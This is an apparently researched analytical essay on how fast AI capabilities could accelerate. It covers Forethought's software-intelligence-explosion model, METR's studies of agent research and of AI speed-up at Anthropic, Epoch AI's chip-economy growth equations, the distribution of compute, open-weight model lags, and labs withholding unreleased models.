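Davidson deliberately chose a cautious figure for software. If software kept improving at the rate later estimates suggest, and developers kept using the same share of the world's chips for their largest runs, effective compute would grow eight- to tenfold a year. Without counting any help from AI, it would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four to four and a half years, about half as long as in his simple calculation. The size of the gap still matters most. At tenfold growth a year, the gaps in his range would take one to eight years to cross.

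In Davidson's simulations, takeoff was also faster if human-level AI was easier to reach. When he lowered his central guess for the size of the training run from 10^36 to about 10^31 operations, the typical takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

### How smooth progress has been

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, in a fairly straight line.

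Seven models set successive records in the ten months after GPT-5. On average, each beat the previous record by 1.8 points, or six to seven weeks of progress at the usual rate, and the largest gain equaled less than three months of progress. Most replaced models that many people were already using. So far, AI has followed much the same pattern as AI Impacts' audio player.

Some steps have been larger. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, and the model that beat it scored only 0.3 points higher. Then OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, and the record rose from 130 to nearly 143 between June and December 2024. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measures for models without reasoning, this was two years' progress in six months. At the slower pace between GPT-4 and June 2024, it was about four. Greenblatt and Mallen mention these models as a possible precedent for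 a large advance in methods. But even four years is well short of the ten that AI Impacts uses to mark a large discontinuity.

Progress has also been faster since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, and the line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems where models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

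The pace may have picked up again in 2026. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's version. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts the progress at 8.6 months, using Anthropic's figures. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index puts the model about seven months ahead of trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), mostly for turning known weaknesses into working attacks.

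These steps are small enough to be evidence against the view that AI advances mainly by rare, enormous leaps. They are weaker evidence about the step to human-level AI. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's study lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can train models heavily. Progress may be slower or less even in work that is hard to check. An index can also rise smoothly while AI crosses a sharp threshold, just as steady gains in reliability can produce a sudden rise in finished 1,000-step jobs.

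Use has grown quickly too, but from a much lower base. By Davidson's arithmetic, automating 1% of the world's cognitive work would add about $500 billion a year to the economy, and the leading developers' revenue is still less than half of that. Revenue understates how much work AI does, since agents cost a small fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. Still, people do most of the world's work without AI, though current models could do a good deal of it. If that remains true when human-level AI arrives, the alternative for many employers will be no AI at all, so copies of it will offer them a much larger improvement than if they already used earlier models. How quickly they adopt it will then depend on how much they have to change before they can use it.

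## What happens when the copies work on AI research and on making chips?

Three million copies of a human-level system would add less than a thousandth to the world's workforce of about 3.5 billion, so they would be hard to notice if they were spread across the economy. But the leading AI companies together employ only about 10,000 people. If a developer put all three million copies to work on AI research, they would outnumber those employees by 300 to one.

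A developer has good reasons to use the copies this way. It can run them at cost, it doesn't need to find customers, and it gets better AI for its money. The research could also lead to more copies, by producing software that needs fewer chips per copy or by speeding up chip production.

### A loop that needs no new chips

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That gives the company 900 times as much research labour.

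This doesn't take an extravagant amount of hardware. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 copies. If a person's thinking is equivalent to ten tokens per second, each copy would have to write 300 tokens per second. That is 9 million tokens per second in total, three times what the training cluster in the earlier example could write. The real cost would be higher because each copy has to run that fast.

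Research wouldn't go 900 times faster, because it also needs computing for experiments, and because people or copies working side by side get in each other's way. With Forethought's middle values, the effect of extra labour is:

pace of software progress ∝ (number of copies)^0.3 × (speed of each copy)^0.5

Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster. If each of them also thinks 30 times faster, progress speeds up by another factor of 5.5, making it 15 times faster in total. Having 1,000 times as many researchers thinking at the original speed would make progress only eight times faster.

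The formula makes fast copies look much better than a simple count of tokens does. In Dean's example, the same chips could run either 440,000 copies or 1,000 copies that are 30 times faster. The faster copies write a fifteenth as many tokens in total, but by the formula they would do research only about 12% more slowly.

Forethought also looked at surveys of AI researchers, whose answers imply that software progress would become 10 to 28 times as fast. Its own estimate is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easiest improvements by then.

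### Whether progress keeps accelerating

After the initial jump, progress could speed up further or slow down again. Better software means more research labour, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Forethought measures this balance with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research labour put into it doubles. Software counts as having doubled when the improvement is as valuable as being able to run twice as many copies on the same chips.

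If r is 1, the extra labour exactly makes up for the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the labour grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling comes sooner:

time for next doubling = time for this doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p, the exponent on the number of copies, is 0.3. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to about 11 days. The table shows what happens after that if r stays constant.

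| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of a doubling after ten of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 258 days |
| 1 | The same | 11 days |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 8 days |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 2.5 days |

The values 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 are the bottom, middle and top of Forethought's range. At the middle value, the acceleration is slight, and most of the speed comes from the initial jump. An eightfold speed-up that held steady would fit eight years of software progress into one. Forethought counts this as four years of AI progress, because it attributes half of recent progress to software and half to growth in computing power.

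The estimate of r starts from a measurement and then goes through five adjustments.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Measured in computer vision: efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better software makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
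| Researchers no longer get bigger machines, where easy improvements are waiting | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting figure comes directly from data on researchers and results, and it is for image-recognition programs. The adjustments rely heavily on judgement, and if any of the last three had been moderately larger, r could have fallen below 1. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that r is above 1 at the start.

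Software can't improve forever, so r must eventually fall to zero. Forethought supposes that the first AI able to automate all AI research will take 10^28 operations to train, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. On those figures, training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought expects large gains beyond that, since people spend little of their lives studying AI and the brain has physical limits that a computer doesn't share. It estimates the total possible gain at between a million-fold and 10^16-fold. This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest gain Forethought found on record was about 100-fold over three years, in training a model as good as GPT-2.

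Forethought combined these guesses in a simulation and found about a 60% chance that software alone would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Forethought kept the number of chips constant, which makes the estimate more cautious, but also assumed that nobody would pause to check whether the new systems were safe or legal. Erdil and Barnett, whose 2025 work Forethought cites, doubt that this kind of explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

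Ryan Greenblatt guesses that progress equivalent to a millionfold increase in training computing, or about six years of progress at the recent pace, might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast. The company would then be able to run 30 million copies instead of 30,000 on the same chips.

### Experiments need the same chips

The main objection is that AI companies have enough people to think of experiments but too little computing power to run them. Inference Magazine cites a Google DeepMind researcher who thought that work on the Gemini models might go five times faster with ten times more computing power. Copies would make the shortage worse, because they run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Inference Magazine argues that the developer should run no copies at all if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers.

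Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and its research chips could run 100,000 equally good copies if it stopped every experiment. Giving 1% of the chips to copies doubles its research staff. By Forethought's formula, this speeds up progress by about 22%, after accounting for the lost experiments. If only experiments limit research, progress slows by 1%. So the disagreement is about how much extra thinking helps without extra computing power.

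Researchers' guesses about how much computing contributes to progress differ widely. The DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times the computing would bring five times the progress implies an exponent of 0.7 for computing, which leaves 0.3 for labour. But researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that with a tenth of the computing they would progress only 40% more slowly, which implies 0.22 for computing and 0.78 for labour. Forethought uses 0.5 for each. If Forethought's other middle values stay the same, r is about 0.7 with the DeepMind researcher's guess and 1.9 with the *AI 2027* figure, so whether the explosion happens depends on which of these rough guesses is used.

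Forethought replies that a huge supply of labour would get more out of each experiment. Copies could test ideas at a smaller scale, choose between them more carefully and catch bugs before they waste a run. By working day and night, they could also reduce the time chips sit idle during experiments. Some improvements, such as better ways of running a finished model, need little computing to test. Forethought adds that software has progressed even though companies haven't been able to run more experiments at the scale of their largest models, because those models have grown as quickly as the supply of computing.

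It also suggests imagining a company with one-thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking at one-thirtieth of the speed. If that company would fall far behind, labour must matter a great deal. This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because labour could matter a lot when it is scarce but very little when it is plentiful. The formula has the same weakness, because it lets extra labour make up for missing experiments without limit. In practice, the copies may eventually have every worthwhile experiment planned and have to wait for results.

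### What $10,000 of agent research buys

In July 2026, METR tested how far AI agents could get on a research problem when they had to pay for their own experiments. The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

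METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contestants said they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model's estimate for the later records was 10 hours per 1%, which METR raised to 16 because the model had underestimated the contestants' hours. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. This leaves out work by people elsewhere whose ideas the contestants borrowed, so the true cost is probably higher.

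METR then gave six models the record-holding program from March 2026, which trained in about 86 seconds, along with 32 chips and up to $10,000 each. It calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the model does at least as well as a person.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero. Their programs seemed faster, but the gains disappeared when METR reran them. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5's improvement was about 1%, which gave it a horizon of $2,300. For comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

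The dollar figures depend heavily on what human progress costs. If a 1% improvement cost $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. If it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The agents' improvements were small, and their size is more certain than the dollar figures.

#### Why a second run finds less

Even if an agent beats a person when each has $1,000 to spend, running it a hundred times won't produce a hundred times the gain. METR explains why by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply. Once they are gone, running the agent again accomplishes little because it still can't reach any higher. A person picks more slowly but can climb, and so keeps finding apples.

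The contest fits this picture fairly well. For humans, the cost of a 1% improvement stayed about the same while contestants cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half. The agents made most of their progress early. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the program, most of which only changed a few settings. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas from the two best models were good enough to accept, and admired one, a faster way of loading data. But he described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for improving other models.

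Copying alone does less to speed up research once the easy improvements have been found. Human researchers bring different educations to a problem, while identical copies share the same blind spots. Forethought's formula treats copies like extra human researchers, so its exponent of 0.3 may be too high. A better model can find improvements that more copies of a weaker model would miss. GPT-5 found nothing at any budget, while GPT-5.5 found worthwhile improvements. For the feedback loop to continue, each generation of AI has to discover how to build a successor that can find harder improvements.

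The test also bears on the argument about experiments, because on this problem good judgement replaced a lot of computing. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents spent 70 to 90% of their money on experiments, though METR thinks this was partly because it gave them constant access to so many chips. The same may not hold for the largest models, because some ideas for them can't be properly tested without millions of dollars of training, while a NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes.

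METR tested agents working alone, and people assisted by AI might do much better. The starting program already included at least one improvement made by AI, which left fewer easy improvements to find. Newer models have since replaced all six that METR tested.

### How much AI sped up research at Anthropic

A more recent study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, found a much larger effect. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing researchers. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

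The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, converted this into a research speed-up in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group concluded that help from AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (80% of a doubling, or 2^0.8). This put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group now expects an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

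The two METR studies are compatible. In July, METR measured agents working alone on a small public problem, while Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and have models that nobody outside the company can use. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. People still judge which ideas to try. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi identifies this judgement as the factor that forecasters most often expect to hold AI research back.

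Reports from Anthropic's staff show that a large gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in progress. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By Forethought's formula, 12 times the labour would make software progress between 2.1 times faster (if it works like extra people) and 3.5 times faster (if it works like extra speed). The AI Futures figure of 1.7 is for all progress, not just software. If half of progress normally comes from computing, which METR is confident didn't cause the acceleration, the software half must be going about 2.4 times faster. That falls within the range from Forethought's formula, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the match may be luck.

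The amount of code merged gives a rough check on researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the code is as good as before, this implies each researcher's total output has more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree.

There are several reasons to doubt the headline figure. METR based it partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its earlier scores may have been too low. Some of the acceleration in late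 2025 had causes other than AI, and reasoning models had already steepened the trend across the industry.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of what METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". The missing parts include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for what happens next. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a passage in which METR says it saw no sign that a lack of computing for experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more data, and isn't confident in that conclusion.

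In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to any extrapolation from test scores, because tests need answers that a computer can check and so favour tidy problems. Naam cites figures on how OpenAI's staff use AI in their own work, which show that the length of task it could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied. METR's estimate is also about well-specified tasks. A company could be improving its models twice as fast on such tasks but much less on the open-ended parts of research, which it would have to automate to get a full software explosion.

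### More chips, and better use of each chip

Epoch AI argues that growth could still accelerate if the software loop runs out and the copies work on making chips instead, because a developer can use extra chips to train a better model as well as to run more copies of it.

The argument follows from two assumptions. Let T be the computing used to train a model and I the computing used to run it. The first assumption is that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so output is proportional to I. The second is the trade between training and inference, where using x times less training takes x^c times more inference for the same output:

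f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

This holds for any x, so we can set x equal to T. The right-hand side becomes f(1, I × T^c), which is the output of a model with one unit of training and I × T^c units of inference. Since output is proportional to inference:

output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though the figure is very uncertain. With c = 1, doubling the chips doubles both I and T, so output rises fourfold. One doubling comes from having twice as many copies, and the other from each copy making better use of its computing. A human economy can double its workforce, but it can't make every worker better by paying to educate one of them for longer.

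#### An economy that makes only chips

Epoch AI then imagines an economy where AI does all the work and the only product is more chips. Let K be the number of chips and q the share of them used for training, with the rest running copies:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

New chips appear at a rate that depends on how many copies are running and how well trained they are, while training builds up in proportion to the chips devoted to it. In Epoch AI's example, c is 1, q is one half, and K and T both start at 1. The equations become dK/dt = KT/2 and dT/dt = K/2. Dividing one by the other removes time:

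dK/dT = T, so K = (T² + 1)/2

Putting this back into the equation for training gives:

dT/dt = (T² + 1)/4, so T = tan(t/4 + π/4)

The tangent becomes infinite when its angle reaches π/2, at t = π, and the number of chips becomes infinite at the same moment. Exponential growth, however fast, never becomes infinite in a finite time, because each doubling takes as long as the last. Here the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

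| Chips (K) | Time reached | Time since last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.30 |
| Infinite | 3.14 | |

*The units of time are arbitrary. If one unit is a year, the chips take about a year to double at first.*

Epoch AI says informally that each doubling of K also doubles T, which would raise the growth rate by a factor of 2^c. This overstates the acceleration, because training builds up over time and its total, T, lags behind the number of chips, K, when chips are multiplying quickly. For any c, dividing the two equations and integrating shows that K eventually grows in proportion to T^(1+c), so T grows only as K^(1/(1+c)). The growth rate of K is proportional to T^c, so it rises by a factor of about 2^(c/(1+c)) for each doubling of chips. With c = 1, that factor is 1.41 instead of 2. Growth still accelerates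 without limit for any c above zero.

#### What stops the chips from multiplying

No real quantity can become infinite, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before t reaches π. One that could fail is the trade between training and inference, which normally works over only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that this limit alone doesn't end the acceleration. As long as T and I grow together, the developer never has to trade very far in either direction, and doubling both still multiplies output by 2^(1+c).

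Even then, the trade must eventually stop working, because every piece of work takes some minimum amount of computing. For example, a computer can't write an original token with less than about one operation, so past some point more training can't make copies any more efficient. T^c then stops rising in the first equation, and the number of chips grows exponentially at a fixed rate, which could still be very fast. The number of doublings before this point depends on the kind of work, and nobody knows what it is for making chips.

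Output also has to stay proportional to the number of copies. This is unlikely if the copies all work on the same chip design and run out of easy improvements, as the NanoGPT agents did. Epoch AI's economy turns all its output into new chips that never wear out, whereas a real economy would have to replace old chips and produce things that people want.

The least realistic feature is that chips are the only equipment. Even if human-level AI made every design and management task in the chip industry instant and free, a developer that needed a new factory would still have to wait for the concrete to set and the machines to arrive. Copies could shorten that wait by planning better or designing robots to do the work, but somebody would have to build the robots first. Until then, the supply chain would still limit the number of chips.

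## Who would get to run the copies?

Running a copy takes both the weights and the chips, and different companies may own them. The number of companies that could offer copies depends partly on how much of the system's cost comes from building it rather than running it.

### Few developers or many

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the language-model business with ordinary software. Once a company has paid for training, serving each extra customer costs less than the average cost per customer, so the company sets low prices to attract as many customers as it can. Such industries tend to end up with only a few companies.

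In the earlier example, a system has a fixed cost of $50 billion and a running cost of $10,000 per worker-year. A developer that sells 10 million worker-years has an average cost of $15,000. A rival with an equally good system that sells only one million has an average cost of $60,000, so it can't match the leader's price without losing money. If the running cost is $200,000 instead, the two averages are $205,000 and $250,000. A company might survive with average costs 22% above the leader's, perhaps by specialising in one kind of work.

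This is why Ord thinks heavy inference could leave more room for smaller developers. But they would still need chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Heavy inference might therefore shift power from the leading developers to the chip owners.

Richer customers could also buy better answers. When nearly all the cost was in training, everyone used much the same model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord compared this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coca-Cola as everybody else. That ended when customers could pay for more computation on each question, and OpenAI was soon charging ten times as much for the version that used the most. Customers can also pay for speed. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offers a version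 of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model that runs two to three times as fast for twice the price (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

### Stolen weights

Ord also argues that high running costs make weights less worth stealing. Suppose training stays at about the level of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times more inference on each task. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model, which costs much more at any large scale. In the original essay, Ord valued stolen weights at the cost of training an equally good model, which was falling about fourfold a year. By that measure, weights that would cost $400 million to reproduce today would be worth $100 million in a year and $25 million in two. Open-weight models also become less valuable to their users, who get the weights free but have to pay for the computing.

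In the GovAI report, Ord more cautiously expects the value of securing weights to fall only "somewhat". A criminal who needs a few very good answers rather than a large workforce can afford to spend heavily on each one. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that, with 10,000 times more inference, performs like one trained with 10^27. A rule based only on training, such as the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, would not cover that model.

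Even a government that already has plenty of chips would gain from stealing the AI, because it would save tens of billions of dollars in development costs and could start running copies at once.

### The price of a scarce copy

Copies will be scarce if customers want more than the available chips can run. The running cost then sets only the lowest price a developer would accept, and the actual price depends on how much the copies' work is worth to the customers competing for them.

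Suppose each copy costs $10,000 a year to run. Law firms want 200,000 copies and would pay up to $200,000 a year for each. Software companies want 400,000 at up to $150,000 each, and call centres want 5 million at up to $40,000 each.

| Copies available | Yearly price | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | $150,000 | Law firms, and a quarter of the software companies' demand |
| 3 million | $40,000 | Law firms, software companies, and about half of the call centres' demand |
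| 10 million | About $10,000 if developers compete | Everyone who wants them |

*Illustrative figures.*

With 300,000 copies, the software companies bid against each other for the copies the law firms leave, which pushes the price up to $150,000 each. The developer takes in $45 billion and spends $3 billion on running the copies. The law firms also gain, because they pay $50,000 less for each copy than its work is worth to them. The call centres get no copies, so their employees keep their jobs for now, even though running a copy would cost only a quarter of what the call centres would pay for one.

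Ten million copies are more than enough, and competition would pass most of the gain to customers. A developer with no competitors could leave some of its chips idle and keep charging $40,000.

A developer keeps nearly all of the $140,000 difference between the first price and the running cost if it is the only one with a human-level system and can rent chips at the ordinary rate. If several developers have equally good systems, they bid up chip rents until most of the difference goes to the cloud companies and their suppliers. Long-term contracts at the old rents would protect a developer for a while.

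OpenAI and Anthropic are exposed to this because they own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own both chips and models, so they would gain in either case.

### Computing by company and country

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers was using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column assumes that each developer uses all its chips to run copies, at the earlier GPT-5 rate of 7 million workers per 480,000 H100-equivalents.

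| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Workers at GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 25 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 23 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 17 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 15 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 9 million |

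OpenAI's interval overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's, and OpenAI had less than three times as much computing as SpaceXAI. Even the fifth-ranked developer could therefore run the most copies if its system needed a third as much computing per task as the others. The order can also change quickly. OpenAI's computing had grown about 17-fold in two years, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Google as well as to Anthropic.

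The differences between countries are much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. Britain, Germany and Japan used to be among the leading countries in supercomputing, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that they now play a marginal role in AI.

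Many AI supercomputers are available over the internet, so a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it. A company in Munich can rent chips in Texas as easily as a company in Dallas can, if the owner and the US government allow it. Their permission would matter more in a shortage, when the owner would have to turn some customers away.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers evading American export controls brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total computing capacity. That total, about 2 million, is only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. China's own factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

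Ord expects export controls to become less effective if progress comes from inference, because a developer can spread inference over many smaller data centres, while a big training run works best in one place. That is a good argument against controls that depend on finding the largest clusters. But when each copy needs more inference, it also needs more chips, so the same limit on a country's total chips would allow it to run fewer copies.

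### How followers avoid the first developer's costs

The second company to build a human-level system can do it for much less than the first, partly because it knows what works. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, its rivals knew that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort. The Chinese developer DeepSeek followed 130 days later by releasing the weights of its own reasoning model, R1. It also published its training method, so the next company didn't have to work that out for itself.

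Followers can also distil a leader's model. *On Kimi K3*, a review of the model that Moonshot released in July 2026, concludes that distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly helped Moonshot catch up, but explained nowhere near all of its progress. Many of the gains came from Kimi K3's size of 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, Moonshot also credits changes to the model's design, which it says turn extra computing and data into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as in the previous version.

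Waiting makes training cheaper, too. If the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold a year, a final run that cost the leader $390 million would cost a follower about $275 million three months later, a saving of less than a third, and $98 million after a year. The follower probably saves more on research, because final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and a follower can skip many of the experiments that failed.

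It can't skip all of them, since the Chinese developer Z.ai also spent most of its research computing budget on things other than final runs. But Z.ai's total spending on research computing ran at only about a twentieth of OpenAI's rate in 2025.

### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on December 3, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open-weight model, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had matched or beaten 93 days before December 3. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American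 open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Two of them concern cybersecurity. One is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, and the other is from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, some with published questions and some with secret ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, based on the length of task that models can complete.

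| What the estimate measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of task, Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Tests with published questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

Followers lag further behind on secret questions than on published ones, which suggests that well-known tests overstate the abilities of their models, which may have trained on similar questions. Most real work consists of problems that no test has published, so the longer lags probably better indicate how soon a follower could match a human-level system.

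The lag in cybersecurity has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI found in earlier tests. Mozilla calculated that the length of the tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely while the developers who are behind depend on the leaders for methods and training data. Mozilla also has an interest in the result because it advocates for open models.

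Even with a lead of a few months, the first developer couldn't charge a high price for long. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which many users pay for the most capable model, but the cost of a task drops steeply once an open-weight model can do it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's tokens already cost half as much as those of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only slightly higher on Artificial Analysis' main index. With human-level AI, the leader could lose most of its premium on ordinary office work within a year and keep it only on work that followers' systems couldn't yet do.

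### Weights without chips

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few people can run the best ones. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips for serving it, according to Tom's Hardware. At $2 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost about $1.1 million a year. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower than the best overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower. Both gaps are larger than the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model.

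At GPT-5's rate, running enough copies to do the work of a million people would take about 69,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost $1.2 billion a year to rent. That is only $1,200 a year per worker, so a company with the weights could easily find profitable work for its copies. But it might not be able to rent that many chips, especially if the first developer was using its profits to rent every chip it could.

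Open weights would mainly change who made the money. Any cloud company could offer the model without paying its developer, so competition would push the price down towards the cost of renting the chips. Something similar may be happening on OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026 had open weights, but in mid-2025 the developers of closed models took 96% of the revenue.

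China's best models are only months behind America's, but the United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity. If a Chinese developer matched an American human-level system within six months, and each copy needed the same hardware, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies.

### Keeping the best models inside the company

A developer doesn't have to sell access to its system. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November 2026, reported that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe those models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources. Staff were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new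 ones.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company is also responsible for how it uses its models itself. The spokesperson added that the company may slow down or hold back even when this costs it money, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

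Some recent delays have been short. Anthropic decided on April 7 to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* says Mythos Preview was the first major language model since GPT-2 in 2019 whose developer delayed general release for fear of disrupting society. Nine weeks later, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version of the same class of model, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported. OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra over the summer. It then decided to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

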